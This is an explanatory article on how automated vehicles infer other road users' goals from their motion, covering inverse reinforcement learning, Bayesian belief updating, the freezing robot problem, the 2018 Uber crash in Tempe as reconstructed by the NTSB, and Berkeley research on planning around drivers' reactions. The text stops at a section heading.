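# Driving Safely Without Knowing What Other Road Users Want: Inferring Goals from Demonstrations

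## What it means to be unsure of another road user's goal

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver for all or part of a journey. Engineers usually split its software into three jobs. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to find what is nearby and how it is moving. Prediction estimates where those things will be over the next few seconds, and planning picks the vehicle's own path. Researchers call the vehicle doing the planning the *ego vehicle*, and the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it *agents*.

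Other road users' motion is hard to predict largely because it depends on their purpose, which no sensor measures. A car nearing a junction may be about to stop or drive through, and for a second or two both can look the same. A road user's *goal* is what they are trying to do, such as cross, yield or merge. A *reward function* is a fuller description. It is a formula that scores behaviour by how well it serves an agent's aims, for example by adding points for keeping up speed and subtracting points for braking hard or passing too close. Some researchers use a *cost function* instead, which is the same formula with the sign reversed.

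*Objective uncertainty* means not knowing which goal or reward function another agent is acting on ("objective" here is a noun meaning "aim"). Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020) use the phrase this way in *LUCIDGames*. Their algorithm estimates each nearby driver's goal forty times a second and keeps the ego vehicle out of the region those drivers could occupy given their plausible goals. In one of their simulations, the ego vehicle and a human driver must both get round an obstacle in the road. The ego vehicle slows at first because the human may either cut in or give way, then moves on once the human's driving has made one of the two much more likely.

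The ego vehicle must choose an action now, based on another road user's observed motion, without knowing that person's goal. It cannot put off the choice until the goal is clear, because holding back is also an action and has its own drawbacks. It can instead keep a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the other road user's possible goals, revise it as that person moves, and choose an action that makes sense given those probabilities.

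### Sensor noise, and what the passengers want

A vehicle faces many uncertainties besides other people's goals, and engineers have workable remedies for several of them. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), a paper on safe motion planning, reviews these uncertainties and their remedies. Feedback control keeps the vehicle within a known distance of its intended path, and a margin around each obstacle absorbs measurement errors. Where the sensors cannot see, such as behind a parked lorry, a planner can add an imaginary obstacle and drive as if it were real. The paper also lists the unknown intentions of other drivers, which differ from the other uncertainties because better instruments do not remove them.

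In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) gave their planner the exact position and speed of every car on a simulated stretch of freeway. The planner lacked only the eight numbers that described each driver's habits. A timid driver in their model prefers to travel at 27.8 metres per second and keep two seconds behind the car in front, while an aggressive one prefers 38.9 metres per second and a one-second gap. Even with perfect sensors, the planner could learn these preferences only by watching how people drove.

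*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts small sensor noise, which varies continuously, with a switch between distinct futures, such as a car that cuts in or does not. A planner can often handle noise by taking the average and adding a margin. But if it averages over a driver's possible goals, it predicts that the car will cut in halfway, which hardly any driver does.

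A third thing a vehicle may not know is what its own passengers want. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, treats this problem and uncertainty about other people's goals with the same mathematics, and the two are easy to confuse. She argues that a robot should not take its own reward function as given, since people are bad at writing down what they want, and that it should treat their corrections and orders as evidence about what the function should be. But a vehicle can ask its passengers what they want, and it is supposed to serve their aims. It only has to predict the aims of an oncoming driver, who has no reason to explain them. Objective uncertainty here always means uncertainty about the goals of people outside the vehicle.

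### Learning a reward function from recorded driving

Before a vehicle can infer anyone's goal from their motion, it needs a model of how people with different goals drive. Researchers usually learn this model from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of human behaviour. In practice, a demonstration is a long list of pairs, each consisting of the situation at one moment and what the person did in it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car joining a congested freeway. Datasets of real traffic trajectories, such as NGSIM, include cars on entry ramps and the traffic they merge into. A researcher can use these recordings to try to estimate how much a typical driver cares about speed and how much about safety.

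*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the name for that recovery. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The inverse version starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. In outline, a common form of the method goes like this:

1. Choose features of driving that might matter to people, say speed, distance from the lane's centre and gap to the car ahead, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ, where each φ is a feature and each w a weight.
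2. Guess the weights and compute how somebody with that reward function would drive.
3. Compare the result with the demonstrations, for example by adding up each feature over a whole trip.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the computed driving and the recorded driving agree.

Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a learned reward function transfers better to new situations than a model trained to copy what drivers did in each situation. A small change in the surroundings can make a copied rule of behaviour useless, whereas a driver who prefers long gaps still prefers them on a different road.

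The weak point of inferring goals from recorded driving is that many reward functions fit the same recordings equally well. Even a function that gives zero for everything fits, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers deal with this by adding assumptions about which explanations to prefer. More data of the same kind does not always help. If every recorded driver who slowed before a certain junction did so both to let others pass and to spare the suspension, we cannot tell from the recordings alone how much each reason mattered.

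Demonstrations also describe drivers in general, whereas the ego vehicle has to deal with a particular one. Le Cleac'h and colleagues treat learning about drivers in general and learning about one driver as two stages of the same process. Inverse reinforcement learning, run beforehand on many people's driving, provides the features and a starting belief. The ego vehicle then narrows that belief by observing the particular driver on the road. Because the second stage has far less data and very little time, their algorithm estimates only a few numbers per driver, such as desired speed or aggressiveness.

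### People who are roughly rational

To go from an observed action to a goal, a planner needs to know how probable that action would be under each goal. If people always took the best action for their goal, one clumsy touch of the brake would rule out every goal for which braking was second best. The usual repair is the *noisily rational* model:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

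The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, we compute the right-hand side for each action the person could take, then divide each result by the total so that they add up to one. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that a person with β = 0 acts entirely at random, and that the person's choices approach perfection as β grows without limit.

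Suppose an oncoming driver can either slow slightly or hold speed, and that slowing is worth 1.4 units more than holding speed if the driver means to yield and 1.4 units less if the driver means to keep going. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of slowing of about 80% for the driver who means to yield and about 20% for the one who means to keep going.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports two defences of the exponential form. The formula gives the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution that fits certain facts about observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent that must spend effort to find out which option is best. The paper adds that there are other plausible models of imperfect choice. Market researchers, for example, often assume that people choose the option they value most after random noise has been added to their valuations.

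A more worrying problem for driving is that the formula treats serious mistakes as very unlikely. If holding speed is ten units worse than slowing, then at β = 1 the model assigns it a probability of about one in 22,000. That may be fair for a driver who has seen the danger. But a driver who is looking at a phone will hold speed regardless, and the model can't account for this unless someone has included distraction among the possibilities.

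Given the model, the arithmetic of belief is Bayes' rule. The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observed action under that goal:

new belief(goal) ∝ old belief(goal) × P(action | goal)

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, built a planner that infers where another car is heading from how it drives. It lists the car's possible destinations, works out the best way to drive to each, and measures how far the car's actual driving falls short of it. In one of their scenes, a car stops and waits at a junction. A driver going straight on would have no reason to stop, so the planner assigns more probability to a turn that requires waiting, and the ego vehicle can use the gap.

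### A left turn across an oncoming car

A small example shows how much depends on how the planner uses its belief. Where traffic drives on the right, the ego vehicle has to turn left across the path of one oncoming car. Past experience suggests a 0.7 chance that the other driver will yield and a 0.3 chance that they will keep going. The ego vehicle can go, wait, or creep forward a little. In the arbitrary units used for the penalties below, 100 represents a dangerous conflict and 5 represents the delay of waiting until the other car has gone.

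| Action | Cost if the driver yields | Cost if the driver keeps going | Expected cost, yielding at 0.70 | Expected cost, yielding at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 0 | 100 | 30 | 9.7 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Creep forward | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

A planner that acts on the likeliest goal alone assumes that the driver will yield, sees a cost of zero in the first row, and goes. It has thrown away a 30% chance of a very bad outcome. A planner that minimises expected cost weighs each outcome by its probability. For creeping that gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2, against 5 for waiting and 30 for going, so it creeps. *Worst-case planning* chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The worst outcomes are 100, 5 and 6, so it waits. (*Conditional value at risk*, the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, offers settings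 in between.)

Now the oncoming car slows slightly. By the noisily rational calculation above, this has probability 0.8 if the driver means to yield and 0.2 if not. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for yielding and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for keeping going. Dividing 0.56 by the sum, 0.62, puts the new belief in yielding at about 0.90. The expected cost of going drops from 30 to 9.7. The expected cost of creeping also drops, to 2.4, so creeping is still the best choice. A worst-case planner still waits, and would wait even if the belief in yielding were 0.99, because it doesn't use the probabilities.

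Going has the lowest expected cost only when the belief in yielding passes about 0.98. A second slight slowing would bring the belief to 0.974, just short of that, and a third to 0.993. The threshold depends on the costs, so a fixed level of confidence can't replace it. Zheng and colleagues mention 0.95 as an illustrative point at which a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled. Here, going at 0.95 would have an expected cost of 5, compared with 2.2 for creeping. If the dangerous conflict cost 1,000 units instead of 100, which seems closer to how most people would weigh a crash, the threshold would rise to about 0.998.

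The strength of the evidence also depends on the model used to interpret it. The same touch of the brake raises the belief to only 0.82 if β is halved, and to 0.97 if β is doubled. The calculation for three slowings treats each one as separate evidence, but a driver slowing for a speed bump would produce all three without intending to yield. A *misspecified model* is one whose list of possible goals or rewards leaves out the true one. Bayes' rule cannot reveal the omission, because it only divides probability among the listed possibilities. One fallback is the *reachable set*, all the positions another road user could physically occupy within a given time, which can be computed without assuming anything about goals.

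Creeping keeps both continuations open while the other driver reveals more about their goal, an advantage that is not included in the table. A *contingency plan* is based on the same idea, with one shared opening and a separate continuation for each possible goal.

Albrecht and colleagues compared much the same choices in simulation, using four traffic scenes with a hundred variations of each. When the ego vehicle had to merge into a queue at a junction, a conservative planner that always gave way took 16.8 seconds on average. Planning on the full belief took 10.8 seconds, and planning on the likeliest goal alone took 10.4. They then changed two of the scenes so that the other car slowed down and then suddenly accelerated straight on. The likeliest-goal planner had collisions in 2–3% of those runs, and the full-belief planner had none. Ignoring the less likely goals therefore saved 0.4 seconds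 in the merging scene, and led to collisions only when the other car behaved oddly. The cars were simulated and followed hand-written rules, and the researchers added the odd behaviour deliberately, so we can learn little from the percentages about how often it happens on a street.

### The robot that stops

Waiting appears to have little downside in the table because there is only one oncoming car. On a busy road more cars follow, and a planner that assumes the worst of each will wait for them all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called the general failure the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

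The simplest way to represent uncertainty about another road user's goal is with predictions that widen over time. A tracking program can estimate where a pedestrian is now fairly well, where the person will be in one second less well, and where they will be in five seconds much less well. If it draws a region around each person's possible positions, the regions grow as it predicts further ahead. A planner that must avoid every region has less and less room. In a crowd, the regions soon merge and block every path, even though there is usually a clear path that a person could walk.

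Trautman and Krause rejected sharper prediction as the solution, writing that uncertainty in the predictions has "little to do with the frozen robot problem". Trautman (2013) works out the argument in full in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Even a planner that knew in advance exactly where everyone would walk would still have to find a way between those fixed paths. As more people fill the same floor, its best route can only get worse, until there is none. Uncertainty adds to the problem, but removing it doesn't solve it, because the planner still doesn't account for people making room. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap for a robot, but will open one when it approaches.

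Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. At densities approaching one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people and the robot as jointly avoiding each other did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. An advanced planner that did not account for this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, because the evasive routes it took to keep out of everyone's way could themselves be hazardous.

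How far this applies to roads depends on how dense the traffic is. Trautman allows that narrower predictions are enough when the crowd is sparse, as it is with one oncoming car, so in the left-turn example better knowledge of the driver's goal would be enough. Merging into dense traffic is closer to the dining hall, since often no gap exists until someone makes one. Dragan describes cars that treat people as moving obstacles and so never manage to merge onto a highway, or get stuck at four-way stops. A planner could also make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone will always give way to it, an option Trautman considered and rejected as obnoxious and dangerous. In his own model, the expectation of cooperation is a starting belief, and a pedestrian who keeps coming overrides it.

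A complete standstill is the extreme case. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that the same fault appears at much lower densities, for instance when an automated vehicle creeps across an intersection. They attribute it to misjudging how willing people are to make room, which changes as two parties get close. They demonstrate this with a single simulated encounter at a doorway, which illustrates the idea more than it establishes it. Creeping can be a sensible compromise, as it was in the left-turn example, but on their reading it can also result from a planner misjudging the other person.

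The problem has persisted through several generations of planners. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, finds that robots trained by reinforcement learning also freeze in crowds, and that the remedies depend on reliable prediction and on balancing safety against forward progress. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoCoNav* that freezing can also occur in optimisation-based planners, because the calculation may have no solution if it treats cautious regions around people as absolute limits. Their planner first finds a path under softer limits, then checks that path and emergency manoeuvres against calibrated error bounds before the robot moves.

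### Harm and lost progress

*Conservatism* means giving up progress to guard against outcomes that may be unlikely. Whether a given amount is worthwhile depends on both the harm avoided and the progress lost. A report of only one is easy to misread, since a vehicle that never leaves the depot has a perfect safety record but makes no progress.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured progress and harm separately. Their simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. Progress was the share of trials in which it succeeded. Harm was the share in which any vehicle braked hard or dropped below 15 metres per second, which they used in place of crashes because their simulated drivers never crash. They ran each planner with several weights on safety, 5,000 trials per weight, and plotted progress against harm. If one planner's curve shows more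 progress than another's at every level of harm, that planner is better however the two measures are weighted, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how many missed exits equal one emergency stop.

A planner that assumed every driver was average usually reached the far lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another planner assumed that each driver's habits changed at random from moment to moment, so that watching a driver would provide no useful information. It was very safe but never succeeded more than 80% of the time. Compared with these two, planning with a belief about each driver typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. The gain over simpler methods that also watched the drivers depended on how drivers' habits were correlated. When a driver's speed determined all their other habits, planning with a single best estimate did nearly as well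 as planning with the whole belief.

For some planners with a poor model of the other drivers, a heavier penalty on unsafe events led to *more* trials with an unsafe event, even though hard braking per kilometre fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say the likely reason for the increase is that the cautious car took longer to change lanes, and so spent more time among drivers it could not predict.

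## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: goals assigned by type of object

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The logs recorded how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

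The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her from then on but never predicted that she would walk across the road.

### A typical goal for each type of object

The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then generated several possible paths for the object from the typical goal of its class and its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already located it. The software normally assigned an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and it could assign a bicycle the same goal.

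The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross by extending their measured motion, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. After reclassifying someone who had walked steadily sideways for two seconds, it treated them as a newly detected object.

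The planners described earlier use a road user's motion as evidence for or against each possible goal. Uber's software instead assigned the goal based on the object's class, so no amount of sideways movement could count against the assumption that a "vehicle" meant to follow its lane.

Uber's system left out the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although pedestrians often did this. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet (116 metres) to the north.

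### From first detection to impact

The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Goal or predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | No goal; static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, with no tracking history |
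| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, with no tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | No goal; static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
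| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly beforehand, mostly in preparation for a right turn at the next junction.

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way, either by remaining where she was or by travelling along the lane next to the car. At 1.5 seconds, with Herzberg already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right. This would have worked if she had been stationary, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

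Classifying Herzberg correctly might have been enough to avoid the wrong prediction, since the software could extend the measured motion of someone it continuously recognised as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes the error to a combination of three faults: the software did not classify her correctly, discarded her history when her class changed, and had no jaywalking goal to assign.

### Room to stop

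When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet, or 74 metres, from the point of collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres.

This assumes that full braking begins instantly. Uber had also limited *jerk*, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time it would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 m/s. Stopping from there would have taken another 16 metres, for a total of 42 metres.

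The car therefore had 32 metres to spare, and could have driven on for about another second and a half before braking. It could have stopped in time without exceeding its own braking limits if it had predicted, by a little over two seconds before impact, that Herzberg might keep walking.

### Action suppression

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation requiring more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. In an emergency, the software began *action suppression*, withholding the planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when it began.

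Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Uber had to choose between caution and smooth driving, since sudden braking is unpleasant for passengers and can catch out the driver behind. Another vehicle ran into the back of the test car in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, but the NTSB does not connect those collisions with false alarms.

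The delay applied when the car had the least time to stop. The car could brake moderately at once, but if it needed to brake hard, it first waited a second, which uses up 20 metres at 20 m/s. The software then applied its maximum braking only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe. A hazard that already requires more than the permitted braking will require even more a second later, unless it moves out of the way. The delay therefore made it very unlikely that the car would ever brake hard for a real obstacle that stayed in its path.

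Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision when suppression began, too close to stop within its limits. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30–35 mph under Uber's jerk limit, or to about 22 mph if the braking had built up four times as fast. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes a similar estimate of 24 mph from Dr. Humphreys, based on the preliminary figure of 1.3 seconds of braking. He thought Herzberg would have had a better chance of surviving at that speed.

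Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set this to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Fortune (2018) reported that the NTSB's preliminary explanation was Uber's wish to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report gives two technical reasons: the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, cite employees and documents for a further motive, a desire to impress Uber's chief executive on a planned demonstration ride.

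Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. Even so, it suggests that a fairly simple response to a person on a collision course could have prevented her death without any inference about her goal.

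### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to records, a television programme was streaming on it at the time. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

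The board also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, removing someone who might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone. The board found that Uber had not controlled the known risk of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

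*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager had emailed safety warnings to executives days before the crash. Uber said in a statement that it had had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan (*Uber's Self-Driving Car That Killed Pedestrian Lacked Tech to Detect Jaywalkers*, Insurance Journal, 2019). The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

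The board does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

### The revised software

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each of the rules that mattered in Tempe. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. At 20 m/s, the higher limit alone shortens the stopping distance from 42 metres to about 32. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

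Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and avoided her.

We can't tell from this how much the new goal contributed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the September version also contained other changes and that it classified Herzberg correctly, which the original software never did. Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms. But it was then testing at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

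### What a belief over goals would have changed

Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, but all of them could assume the same goal, such as a vehicle following its lane. A planner with a belief over several goals would have given crossing some probability from the start and raised it as Herzberg moved sideways.

Suppose the car initially assigned a 1% chance that an object in that lane was crossing the road, and that each observed sideways movement was ten times as likely from an object that was crossing as from one that was not. Bayes' rule then raises the chance of crossing to about 9% after one movement, 50% after two and 91% after three. In the left-turn example, the penalty was 100 units for a dangerous conflict and 5 for a delay. With those penalties, slowing down is worthwhile once the chance of a conflict passes 5%, so the car would have slowed after the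 first movement.

If the car had braked gently, at 2 m/s², from 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have reached the same spot about a second later and at roughly half the speed. If the estimated probability that the pedestrian was crossing had kept rising, the car could have braked harder.

The car would also slow down unnecessarily more often. At a belief of 9%, the planner would slow for about ten objects that were not crossing for every one that was. Uber introduced action suppression to avoid needless braking. A belief would not have removed that problem, but it would have let the car respond slightly to a small risk instead of ignoring Herzberg until it needed an emergency stop.

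The calculation also requires that crossing be on the list of possible goals and that the planner keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber's software met neither condition. If crossing is missing from the list, the model is misspecified, and no amount of sideways movement can raise the probability of crossing above zero. If the planner discards the history, that probability drops back to 1% at each change of class. A probabilistic planner with Uber's list of goals and treatment of history could have made much the same mistake.

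Uncertainty about the class itself needs similar treatment. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) built a prediction model that receives the probability of every class at each moment, together with up to two seconds of the object's past motion. The model can therefore predict the path of an object that might be a bicycle or a pedestrian without first choosing between them. On data from Tokyo, where the class probabilities reflected real uncertainty, the model's average error three seconds ahead was 1.35 metres, compared with 1.41 metres for a version that received only the most likely class. The improvement is small, but the full model was also better at estimating how likely different paths were. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) found that giving a model the uncertainty in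 an object's measured state likewise made its predictions less overconfident.

The benefit almost disappeared on a larger driving dataset from Lyft, because the class probabilities there were nearly always close to 0 or 1. They were often this extreme even when the most likely class changed, which happened to 2.1% of the objects. In one case, a pedestrian waiting to cross the road appeared as a car. Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the labels by majority vote over half a second, but this corrected only 1–3% of the switches. If Uber's classifier was similarly overconfident, passing its probabilities to a better planner would have helped little in Tempe, and keeping the record of Herzberg's movement would probably have helped more.

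Better inference would have helped only if it had come early enough. From 1.2 seconds before impact, the software's prediction was right, but its braking rules prevented it from acting. A belief over goals would not have changed those rules, switched Volvo's emergency braking back on or made the operator look up. It also would not have guaranteed a correct prediction, as Waymo's later errors on public roads show. Uber still needed a way to limit the damage when its software mispredicted what someone would do.

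## The Berkeley driving experiments, 2016: learning drivers' rewards and planning on their reactions

Uber's software predicted a path for each road user and then planned the car's path around it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that this way of planning ignores how an automated car changes what nearby drivers do. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, built a planner that learned a driver's reward function from demonstrations and used it to predict how the driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make. The planner then chose the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome for the car.

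Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains the mathematics and the experiments. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined the method with another idea from 2016, in which the car moves partly to find out what kind of driver it is dealing with.

### Why treating people as obstacles makes a car wait

Let c be the car's plan, a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and let h be the human driver's sequence over the same period. A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle settles on one prediction, ĥ, and then looks for

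the c that maximises Rcar(c, ĥ),

where Rcar is the car's reward function. The prediction ĥ stays the same whatever the car does, so the planner cannot find a manoeuvre that persuades someone to make room. If the traffic leaves no gap, the best available plan is to wait. The Berkeley planner replaces the fixed prediction with a response:

response(c) = the h that maximises Rhuman(c, h)

best plan = the c that maximises Rcar(c, response(c))

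Suppose an automated car wants to move into a lane where a human driver is almost level with it. Merging behind the human is worth 1 unit to the car. Merging ahead is worth 5 if the human brakes and −50 if the human holds speed. For the human, braking is worth −2 and holding speed with a car cutting in is worth −50. A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle predicts that the driver will continue at constant speed, so it values merging ahead at −50 and merges behind. The Berkeley planner calculates that braking will be better for the driver once the car is in front, so it values merging ahead at 5 and merges ahead. Sadigh and colleagues' conference poster shows the same contrast in their simulator.

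Sadigh's thesis starts from a more general model, a two-player game in which neither player knows the other's reward function. She doesn't solve it directly because the computation is prohibitive even with a limited set of actions, and because people don't seem to compute game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks. In her simplified version, the car commits to a plan and the human responds to it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of the research, calls this a leader–follower game.

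### Fitting a driver's weights

The demonstrations came from one person driving in a simulator among several automated cars that followed fixed routes. The simulator showed the road from above. The researchers wrote the driver's reward as a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + … + w₅φ₅, and chose the main features by hand:

- closeness to the edge of the road, in the form exp(−kd²), where d is the distance to the edge and k sets how quickly the feature fades
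- distance from the middle of the lane, with a similar shape
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading lines up with the road
- closeness to another car, a bell-shaped bump that is longer in that car's direction of travel

Only the weights came from the data. To find them, the researchers used *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which applies the noisily rational model to a whole sequence of actions:

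P(h | w) = exp(Rhuman(h)) / ∫ exp(Rhuman(h′)) dh′

The integral covers every sequence h′ the driver could have chosen, so the probabilities add up to one. There is no separate rationality coefficient β because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

The slope of the log-probability with respect to a feature's weight equals the feature's total in the demonstration minus its expected total under the model. So if the model's drivers pass closer to other cars than the real driver did, the procedure increases the penalty on closeness.

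Suppose there are only two ways to pass another car, identical except that one adds a unit of closeness. If a driver takes the roomier way in 88 passes out of 100, the penalty w must satisfy eʷ / (1 + eʷ) = 0.88, which gives w ≈ 2. For a driver who takes it in 73 passes out of 100, w is about 1.

Real drivers choose from a continuous range of manoeuvres, so the integral has no simple solution. Sadigh used an existing approximation that includes only alternatives close to what the driver did. A demonstration therefore only has to be good compared with small variations on it; it doesn't have to be the best manoeuvre overall.

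### Planning through the reaction

To improve a plan, the planner needs to know how a small change in c affects the car's reward. The change has a direct effect and an effect through the human:

dRcar/dc = ∂Rcar/∂c + (∂Rcar/∂h) × (dh/dc)

An obstacle planner in effect sets dh/dc, the human's reaction, to zero. The Berkeley planner calculates it. At the driver's best response, a small change in h brings no further gain, so ∂Rhuman/∂h = 0. This must remain true after the car adjusts its plan and the driver adjusts in turn, which implies

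dh/dc = −(∂²Rhuman/∂h²)⁻¹ × ∂²Rhuman/∂h∂c

The mixed derivative, ∂²Rhuman/∂h∂c, measures how much the car's change of plan alters the driver's incentive to brake or steer. The other derivative measures how quickly the driver's reward drops as they depart from their best action. A driver reacts strongly if the incentive changes a lot and departing from their current course lowers their reward only slightly. The car takes the first action of its plan, then repeats the calculation from the new situation.

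The planning is inconsistent with the learning, because the fitted model describes a driver who sometimes chooses badly, but the planner assumes a perfect response. In the merging example, the planner values merging ahead at 5, as if the human were certain to brake. If the human fails to brake with probability p, the expected value is 5(1 − p) − 50p, which falls below the value of merging behind once p passes about 7%. Sadigh names planning on a range of probable reactions as a next step.

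### What the car did, and how ten drivers reacted

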